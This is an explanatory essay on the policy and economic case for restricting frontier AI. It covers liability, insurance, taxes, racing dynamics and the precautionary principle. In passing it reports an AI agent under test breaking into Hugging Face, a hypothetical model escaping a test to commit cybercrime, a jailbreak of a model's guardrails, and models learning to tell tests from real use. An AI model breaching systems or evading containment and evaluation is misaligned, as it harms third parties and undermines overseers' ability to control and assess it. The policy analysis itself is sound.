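# Justifications for Restricting the Development and Deployment of AI Systems

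## What is restricted, and what a justification must show

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on building, using or releasing an AI system. Governments have long restricted medicines, aircraft, industrial chemicals and nuclear power, and they tend to give similar reasons: the product can hurt people who never bought it; nobody yet knows how bad the harm could be; the risk is higher than the public should have to bear; a mistake would be permanent; buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these among the standard grounds for regulation. It also lists the standard objections: rules can suppress innovation, protect established firms and push activity into places with laxer law. Whether the reasons for restriction hold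 for AI depends a good deal on what a government proposes to restrict, and at what point.

### Development, deployment and the kinds of model

A model, the trained core of an AI system, is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust these numbers over long runs on text, code and images until the model performs well. Development means training, modifying and testing a model, and using it inside the developer's own organisation, for instance to write software or help research the next model. Deployment means making the model available to people outside that organisation. The developer may sell a product that contains the model, offer access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights. A model with published weights is usually called "open weights", and anyone can copy, run and alter it.

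So the line separates what happens inside the company from what happens outside it, and has little to do with whether the model is finished. A rule written for one side of that line can miss harm that starts on the other. In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after the AI company OpenAI disclosed that an agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. On its face, the bill would not cover that breach.

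A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. The same model may draft a contract, fix a program and explain a reaction in organic chemistry. A model that only reads mammograms is not general-purpose. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It can stop being a frontier model without changing, because more capable models are built.

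Some governments prefer to regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain took this approach. Ministers told existing regulators to govern AI lightly at the point of use, and chose not to regulate the development of frontier models. This works best where a use has an obvious regulator, as lending and medicine do. It is less effective against dangers that arise before a model has users.

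### Disclosure duties and restrictions

A duty only to disclose is not a restriction. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the clearest example. It mainly requires a company to publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, and the company needs nobody's permission to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends this approach as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

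It is not always clear whether a measure is a restriction. If a state can fine a developer for breaking its own published promises, disclosure begins to work like a condition whose content the developer chose. A duty to undergo audits is not a restriction as long as the developer may continue whatever the auditor finds. Government requests can work as restrictions even without a rule behind them. In July 2026, when the White House was preparing a review of advanced models before release, officials described it as voluntary, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether it was. A company's own decision to wait is a separate case. In late 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to.

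### The forms of restriction, from mild to severe

The mildest restriction is a condition on sale, which lets the developer release the model only with certain features or within certain limits. New York's governor signed a law of this type in October 2026 for chatbots that minors use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the law restricts emotionally manipulative responses, among other things, from June 2027.

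Another kind of restriction limits access to selected users. In late June 2026, the US Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, a model exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, to government-approved entities. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

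Approval before release keeps the model from everyone outside the company until an authority has agreed. People use "approval" for both a licence and a veto. Under a licence, the developer must show that the product is safe enough, and if the authority does nothing, the product stays off the market. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the authority steps in, so the government must prove danger. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress proposes a narrow veto. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

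When approval is required before training, there is no model to test yet, so officials would have to judge from the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of earlier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline on 30 November 2026 that partly adopts this approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that the outline includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors. A Greek account, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), adds that the government could block training when capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not kept up. This power is again a veto, which is less restrictive than a full licence for training.

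A temporary halt stops work that is already under way, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order one for a particular system after an incident. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes a campaign by a group called Irreplaceable for a much wider halt, covering all frontier development, to give Congress time to write good law.

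A permanent ban stays in force even if the technology is later proved safe, unless lawmakers change the law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one for "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Bans depend heavily on how they define what is prohibited. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a commentator generally wary of new regulation, raises this problem for proposals to pause or prohibit AI that improves itself. He asks whether they would cover engineers who use a coding agent to improve the software that trains the next model. Without an answer, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. An approval system has the same difficulty, but an official can examine a doubtful case when it arises.

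This order of severity holds only when the restrictions have the same scope. A two-week halt on one model is far less severe than requiring a licence for every training run in the country.

The older industries mix these forms, and their rules begin at different stages:

| Product | The limit in one line | Stage at which it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker needs permission to test a new drug on people, and approval to sell it | Before human trials, then before sale |
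| Aircraft | The aviation authority certifies the design, then the airworthiness of each aircraft | After design and test flights, before normal service |
| Chemicals | In the EU, makers and importers above a set tonnage must register a substance with safety data; some dangerous substances need authorisation for each use | Before manufacture or import in quantity, then before use |
| Nuclear power | The operator needs a licence to build a reactor and to run it | Before construction, then before operation |

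A chemist can make and study a new compound in the laboratory without the approval needed to sell it as a drug. Building a power reactor requires a permit from the start, because a reactor can harm its neighbours whether or not anyone buys the electricity. People who favour approval before release tend to think of AI as being like a drug. Approval before training makes more sense if a model is more like a reactor, but neither analogy justifies a restriction by itself.

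### Six questions for any restriction

Restrictions are enforced with penalties, so their defenders must explain why coercion is justified. To give a sound justification, they have to answer six questions.

1. Is there a harm of the kind that warrants coercion? Injury to people who did not agree to the risk is the plain case. Losing customers to a better product is not.
2. Is the harm likely enough, or grave enough? A small chance of mass death can matter more than a near-certain nuisance, but there has to be some reason to believe in the chance.
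3. Would milder means fail? These include disclosure, damages after the event, taxes, and any less severe form of restriction.
4. Would the restriction prevent the harm? It may not, if others supply the same ability or the work moves abroad. What counts is the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.
5. Is the burden proportionate? The burden includes benefits that people lose and things they are no longer free to do, as well as the developer's costs.
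6. Is the right body deciding? It needs legal authority, enough knowledge, and independence from the firms it oversees. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often ends up serving the industry, since firms have far more at stake in each rule than any single voter.

The American order that took Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 is a good test case. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under export-control rules. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all users.

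Cyberattacks on third parties are clearly a kind of harm that can justify a restriction, but their likelihood is harder to judge. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's guardrails, but Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow one, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic also said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is true, the order did little to hinder attackers, and a rule based on nationality would not have stopped American criminals in any case. As for milder means, the department restored access for approved entities after two weeks and lifted the order on 30 June, once the company had promised to address the security risks. One could conclude that talks should have come first, or reply that the company made the promise because the models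 were off.

Anthropic called the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users disproportionate, though the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The case for using export controls looks even weaker. Until then, US export controls on AI had concentrated on chips and tools, and the letter raised legal questions about whether they can govern access to a model at all. Anthropic does support some restrictions, and in the same week it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

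An argument can pass the six questions for one restriction and fail them for a stricter one. If buyers cannot judge a model's safety, that is a fair reason to require labels, and perhaps to have an agency test models before sale. It is not a reason to forbid training, because a model that never leaves the developer has no buyers to protect. The risk of harm to outsiders can justify restrictions before sale, since a model can cause such harm from inside the company, but even then a delay or a security rule might be enough without a ban on training.

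Much of the dispute over AI law in late 2026 is about this point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes the danger seriously enough to propose mandatory testing and speed limits, but holds that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Casar has a similar fear but wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. More evidence of danger will not settle this disagreement by itself, because they differ on whether milder measures would fail, what a halt would achieve while others continued, and what its downsides would be.

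### The position in December 2026

The European Union, South Korea and California have binding rules in force that cover frontier models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Most of the duties concern published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and few make a developer wait for permission. The EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it also requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reduce the risks they find, and it lets the European Commission order a model off the market. China requires a security assessment and a filing before many public chatbots launch, mainly to control content. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November,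 and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading frontier bill is under revision. On 18 November, California published recommendations for broader safety legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Neither these recommendations nor the federal bills that would let an official or a judge stop a model are law.

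## Harm to outsiders: liability, taxes and regulation

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms people downstream who neither own it nor buy its goods. An AI company can also harm outsiders if criminals use its model to attack a hospital, or if a model still under test breaks into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face. Externalities are the standard economic reason for a government to intervene, but it could make developers pay for the harm, through damages or a tax, and leave them free to build and release what they like. Anyone who wants a restriction has to explain why payment is not enough.

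### Why a developer takes too little care

A developer can make its AI systems safer by spending money on longer testing, better security for the weights or staged release, though each additional million dollars usually achieves less than the one before. A developer that cares only about profit stops when another dollar of spending would save it less than a dollar. Society is better off if the developer continues until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, whoever suffers it. If some of the harm falls on people who cannot make the developer pay, the developer spends too little on safety, and this is the case for intervention. Private bargaining will not correct the problem, because the possible victims number in the millions and do not know who they are.

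*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses this reasoning mathematically. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A developer that faces lawsuits instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the developer owns. The term *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the two amounts, because the developer cannot pay more than it owns. A developer that could not pay the full damages is called "judgment-proof". The two sums match only when a lawsuit is certain and the developer can pay the full damages.

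Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and care costing $2 billion would cut that chance to 0.2%.

| Whose losses | Expected loss without care | Expected loss with care | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Developer with $50 billion, lawsuit certain | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Developer with $50 billion, even chance of a lawsuit | $0.25 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion |
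| Developer with $250 billion, lawsuit certain | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |

Society gains $4 billion from a precaution that costs $2 billion. The developer with $50 billion in assets would save only $0.4 billion, so it does not take the precaution. It acts as if the worst possible accident would cost $50 billion, because others bear any loss beyond that. It would still pay $300 million for a measure with the same effect, but it would need $250 billion in assets to break even on the $2 billion precaution.

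### Damages or safety rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) argues that the choice between damages and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Damages usually have an advantage over regulation where knowledge is concerned, because a developer knows its model and customers better than an official does, and the threat of a lawsuit lets it choose its own precautions. In Shavell's mathematical model, a regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, so the safer firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little. This is a good argument against detailed rules for the thousands of companies that build ordinary products on top of AI models. It is weaker for frontier models, because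 officials could examine each of the few frontier developers separately, and the developers themselves may not know what a new model can do. Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not, such as an intelligence agency that knows who is trying to steal a company's model weights.

Whether an AI developer could pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money. Trout used a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that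 it had reached $852 billion that March. The leading firms now look able to pay $20 billion, but not $500 billion. A company's valuation is also a poor guide to what victims would recover, because it reflects hopes of future profit, which would shrink after a disaster. Even a rich parent company may limit its exposure by putting risky work in a subsidiary with little money.

AI can cause harm that victims cannot trace to its source, or that is spread thinly over many people. In either case, whoever is responsible is likely to escape a lawsuit. Often, too, the person who directly harms the victim is a criminal using the developer's system. Under ordinary American negligence law, the victim has to show that the developer fell short of reasonable practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that following industry custom is not a complete defence.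 In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although going without one was common. A court could similarly use published safety standards against a careless AI developer. But Kierans and colleagues find that developers reveal little about how they test and secure their models, which makes negligence hard to prove. They want AI law to adopt a rule from nuclear power, under which operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate.

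Courts mostly spend money after something has gone wrong, while inspectors cost money every year. Liability is therefore cheaper to run when there are many firms and accidents are rare. But an agency overseeing a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the harm in the example.

On these four tests, liability seems better suited to everyday harms from AI, and safety regulation to rare, very large ones. A government can use both, and *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) concludes that this is generally best. The regulatory standard can then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability, because the fear of damages leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. But liability adds nothing to regulation when firms can pay so little in damages, or are so unlikely to be sued, that none of them does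 more than the rules require. The worst accidents with frontier models may come close to this case.

### Could stronger liability do the job?

Lawmakers could try to repair liability before they turn to restrictions. One proposal is strict liability, under which the injurer pays even if it was careful. Shavell explains in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) that this rule, unlike negligence, makes the injurer consider how much of an activity to do as well as how carefully to do it. In the example, a release with every reasonable precaution still carries $1 billion of expected harm. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for that harm, so it has no reason to make fewer such releases. Strict liability gives it a reason, but a developer with $50 billion would still count only $0.1 billion of the harm.

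American courts might not extend strict liability to AI. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, according to *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018). Shavell accepts the first requirement but rejects the second, because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are. For example, a court could refuse to apply strict liability to chatbots because they are widely used, even if they were dangerous. A victim might have more success with a claim about training a frontier model, because few companies do that yet.

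The European Union has gone further. It abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

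This should make it easier to win a claim against the seller of a faulty AI product. It does less about the harms from frontier AI that worry people most. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a hospital could not recover its own losses after a cyberattack, though an injured patient might. A model that escapes during training or testing is also hard to bring under the directive, which covers products that a firm has placed on the market or put into service. The developer's assets still limit what victims can collect.

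### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance could make up for some of a developer's lack of assets. The premium replaces a small chance of a bill the firm couldn't pay with a certain yearly cost. If the insurer charges safer developers less, even a firm with little money has a reason to take care. The insurer can also inspect the firm, require particular safeguards or refuse cover. But insurance carries a risk of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else will pay.

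Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurance would help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers. One example is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits serious cybercrimes. Market pressure does little to prevent such accidents, and founders tend to be overconfident about them. Trout expects insurance to help much less with accidents that hurt customers, who can take their business elsewhere, or with small, frequent harms. Developers cannot insure themselves against harm they do on purpose.

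Existing insurance policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A judgment-proof developer also has no reason to buy cover, because it would be insuring against debts it will never pay. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure, but only against catastrophic accidents, and ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout cites some support from environmental law, where studies found that firms unable to pay for spills took less care and that compulsory insurance can help. But the requirement would itself be a restriction, since a developer that could not find cover would not be allowed to operate. Its effect would also depend heavily on the insurers, which in other industries have sometimes underpriced cover to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

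Even good insurance does not fully cover the largest accidents. If the developer in the example had $20 billion of cover in addition to its $50 billion of assets, and its premium fell exactly in line with the risk, taking care would save it $0.56 billion, still far less than the $2 billion it would cost. The surplus of all American property and casualty insurers was about $1.1 trillion in the data Trout used, so a single $500 billion claim would take nearly half of it. Nuclear power has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for radiological damage at the insurance available to the industry. Because this does not limit the harm itself, as Kierans and colleagues observe, reactors need a licence as well as insurance.

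### Taxes and fixed limits

The large advantage of a tax equal to the expected harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, over damages is that the developer pays before the accident. In the example, the developer would owe $5 billion if it released the model without care and $1 billion if it took care first. It can afford either sum, so it would spend $2 billion on care to save $4 billion in tax. Trout has proposed a similar charge for disasters too big for private insurers, in which the government would charge developers a premium based on their risk.

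But to set the tax, an official needs to know that the chance of disaster is 1% without the precaution and 0.2% with it. An official who knew that could order the precaution instead. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a standard work on the choice between charging for an activity and limiting it, Weitzman likewise argues that setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. With perfect information, it makes no difference whether the government sets a price or a quantity.

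The choice matters when the government is unsure what safety will cost the firms. If it sets a price, firms decide how much safety to provide, so its mistakes show up in the amount of safety. If it fixes the amount, its mistakes show up in the cost. Weitzman derived a formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of safety. C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms add more safety, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of one more unit falls. A price is better if Δ is positive, and a fixed quantity is better if it is negative. With σ² and C″ both equal to 1, a B″ of −0.5 gives a Δ of +0.25, while a B″ of −4 gives −1.5. A fixed quantity is therefore better when a small shortfall in safety does a lot more damage than a small error in cost. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that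 needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be foolish to offer a price per flight and hope that enough pilots turn up.

The harm from wrong answers and spam probably grows roughly in proportion to their volume, so a tax suits them. But if the danger jumps once a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a tax set slightly too low could be disastrous, and a fixed limit would be safer.

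The formula assumes that somebody can measure the quantity, but nobody can measure the danger that a model creates. Weitzman mentions a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an inspector can check whether a developer ran certain tests or secured its weights. Prices also work best when there are many producers whose costs are largely unrelated, because each then decides how much to do based on its own costs. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so this advantage is probably small.

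### The case for liability over bans

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) makes one of the more careful economic arguments against early restriction. In the model, society can pursue two competing technologies. Either may turn out to be harmful, and society can find out only by using them. Once one has proved harmful, the government can ban research on it, ban or tax its use, or make its users and suppliers liable for the harm.

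Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research comes last. Suppose the first version of a technology gives benefits of 10 and does harm of 15, so it should not be used. If an improved version would give benefits of 20 and still do harm of 15, society would want that version. A ban on use would keep it off the market, while a tax or liability would allow it. A research ban is worse because people may go on using the harmful first version while nobody is allowed to improve it. Liability does better than the tax because the tax applies only to harm that the government has already confirmed, while the prospect of damages also makes people consider harm that has not yet appeared in the rival technology.

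This argument is strong for harms that society can detect, survive and correct, but it does not apply well to catastrophes. The ranking depends on the harm being smaller than the benefits of the improved version. When the harm is greater, no version is worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban becomes stronger. Harm in the model also comes only from adoption, which leaves out damage caused by a frontier AI system still in the laboratory. Gans allows for firms that cannot pay in full, but caps what they owe at the value the technology produces, and concedes that even workable liability is a fairly optimistic assumption.

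Liability can also discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. If AI development responded in the same way, liability would be a less mild alternative to restriction than it is supposed to be. But the study's figure measures only patents, not how many of the missing implants would have been safe or how many patients escaped injury, so the fall could be a loss, a gain or some of each. AI developers may also react differently from implant makers.

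### The race between firms

Competition might lead even a developer rich enough to pay every claim to take too little care. Suppose two equally good developers are racing for a market worth $40 billion in profit. If only one spends time on testing, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 30%, which lowers its expected profit by $8 billion. The tests themselves cost another $2 billion. Testing would therefore cost the firm $10 billion and save it $4 billion in expected damages, so it skips the tests.

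The firm loses the $8 billion, but society does not, since the rival gains it. Testing therefore costs each developer much more than it costs society. If the law makes both of them test, neither falls behind and each pays only the $2 billion. Damages alone would not have produced this result, even if the developers had unlimited assets and were certain to be sued.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can give up some safety for speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can better information about how capable the teams are, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for laws that rely on disclosure. Publishing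 how developers protect the public would be safer than publishing how close they are to the next breakthrough.

The race also affects safety research, which Trout notes is expensive at the start and gives much of its benefit to competitors, who can copy the results. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the firm responsible would bear only part of that loss too. Firms do sometimes compete to be safer, especially if customers can see the difference and are themselves at risk. That competition helps a company choosing a reliable coding agent but does little for a stranger whose bank account the agent empties. A firm may also wait voluntarily, as Anthropic did for six weeks, but the longer it waits, the more it could lose to a rival that does not. A national rule solves this problem only among the firms it covers, so races between states need a different solution.

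### Benefits to outsiders

AI also has positive externalities, because developers do not capture all the value of what they make. A drug found with an AI model may help patients who never pay the AI company, and rivals learn from each successful product. Gans points out that, for this reason, economists usually worry that innovation is too slow, and cites studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. If the benefits to outsiders are larger than the harm, perhaps the government should subsidise AI instead of restricting it.

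Some of these gains go to paying customers rather than outsiders. A firm that saves money with an AI model pays for the model, so the developer already has a reason to provide it. The other gains do go to outsiders, and they are a strong reason against a general tax on AI or a halt to all of it, which would reduce the good uses along with the bad.

Benefits to outsiders weigh less heavily against a particular precaution. In the example, care leaves society $2 billion better off if the model comes out in the same form and at the same time. If the tests delay the release and outsiders lose more than $2 billion of benefits as a result, the precaution is not worth taking. The relevant figure is therefore the benefit people lose because of the precaution, which may be far less than the total benefit of AI. A government also need not use one policy for both benefits and harms. It can subsidise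 medical research with AI and require developers to guard their models' weights.

### A price, a duty of care or a prohibition

Making developers pay is the right response to harms that are modest, fairly common and traceable. Examples include a model copying a writer's work, giving a customer bad advice or damaging a client's software. The victim usually knows whom to sue, and the developer can pay and is better placed than an official to decide how to prevent the next case. Strict liability is attractive because it also discourages firms from doing too much of an activity that remains risky despite precautions. If the harm is common but each victim loses too little to sue, a tax or a fine for each incident makes more sense.

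Mandatory precautions are suited to harms that a developer could reduce at reasonable cost but would not pay for in full, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a model's escape from a test. The damage could exceed the developer's assets, the victims may have no dealings with the developer, and competitors gain if it stops to fix the problem. In these cases, the requirement has to begin during development, before the danger arises. Developers should also remain liable for harm, so that they have an incentive to do more than the minimum.

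A prohibition needs a stronger justification, because the activity must do more harm than good even with the best available precautions. In the example, a careful release costs $2 billion and leaves $1 billion of expected harm, so a ban makes sense only if the release's total benefits to everyone would be less than $3 billion. If no precaution worked, the threshold would be $5 billion. This test can justify keeping one dangerous model or ability off the market while similar ones remain on sale. A ban on all frontier development would be much harder to justify because the benefits lost would be so much larger. The 1% in the example is invented, and experts do not agree on the number for real frontier models.

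## The precautionary principle

Damages, taxes and cost-benefit tests all need an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and nobody has a reliable one for frontier models. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding without such an estimate, which allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it. West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s, and versions now appear in many treaties and in EU law. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

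### The parts of a precautionary rule

Most versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts. A harm condition sets how bad the possible damage has to be. A knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it. If both conditions hold, the rule prescribes a response, such as a ban, a delay or further research.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* treats all three parts as adjustable and gives two example rules. The first bans an activity if irreversible harm is merely possible. The second requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then calls for switching to an alternative if one is feasible. The first rule would ban nearly all frontier models, because almost any capable model could contribute to irreversible harm. The second might lead a developer to sell a version of the model without its most dangerous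 knowledge of biology.

### Three versions and one model

Suppose a developer has finished a new frontier model. Tests suggest that it could give an amateur more help making a pathogen than existing models can, but the results are ambiguous, and biologists disagree about whether the extra help matters.

The United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* contains the standard weak version of the principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The declaration concerns the environment, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Officials who followed it could not refuse to act on a new AI model just because biologists disagree about its risks. They would still have to decide whether to order more tests, limit the model to vetted customers or leave it alone. The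 declaration also does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stricter version. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the text does not mention cost. Under this version, the new model would probably stay off the market until its developer could show that it was harmless, and ambiguous test results would not be enough to show that. The decision process would have to be open to people the model might affect and examine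 every alternative, including doing nothing.

Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible, and go further only if it gives reasonable grounds for concern. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, which the Commission regards as a political judgement, and may choose not to act. Any measure must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with their measures in comparable fields. It must also take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. Health counts for more than economic considerations, but officials should not aim for zero risk. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

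Under the Commission's version, officials could delay the new model for more tests, or allow its release with the dangerous biology answers blocked, and review the limit when they had better evidence. They would have to treat a rival's equally capable model the same way. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement if, as the company claimed, other public models had similar weaknesses.

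The European Commission decides case by case who bears the burden of proof. In the EU, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must produce evidence of safety before sale. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. Authorities can shift the burden to the producer as a precaution, but the Commission rejects doing so as a general rule. Frontier AI is a good candidate for the shift because the developer has the model, the staff and the test results, and outsiders see little of this.

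The standard of proof matters as much as who must meet it. A developer can pay for thorough testing, but it cannot prove that no user will ever find a dangerous use for its system. The strictest versions of the principle would block an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur, which is a higher standard than a criminal conviction requires. In 1988, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this "trial without error". According to the American magazine Reason, he objected that people who must know every outcome in advance cannot do anything at all.

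### What the evidence on AI supports

Whether AI satisfies a knowledge condition depends on the harm in question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This gives reasonable grounds for concern in the Commission's sense, though it falls well short of proof.

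The evidence that humans could lose control of AI is thinner. In early 2026, AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, though they were improving in some of them. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which made good test results less reassuring than before. The Hugging Face breach five months later was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that a test environment may fail to contain a model.

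Estimates of the chance of outright catastrophe come from asking people, and they vary with who is asked and how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording must have affected the answers. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

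For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, and were rewarded for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The AI specialists' final median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the researchers brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics.

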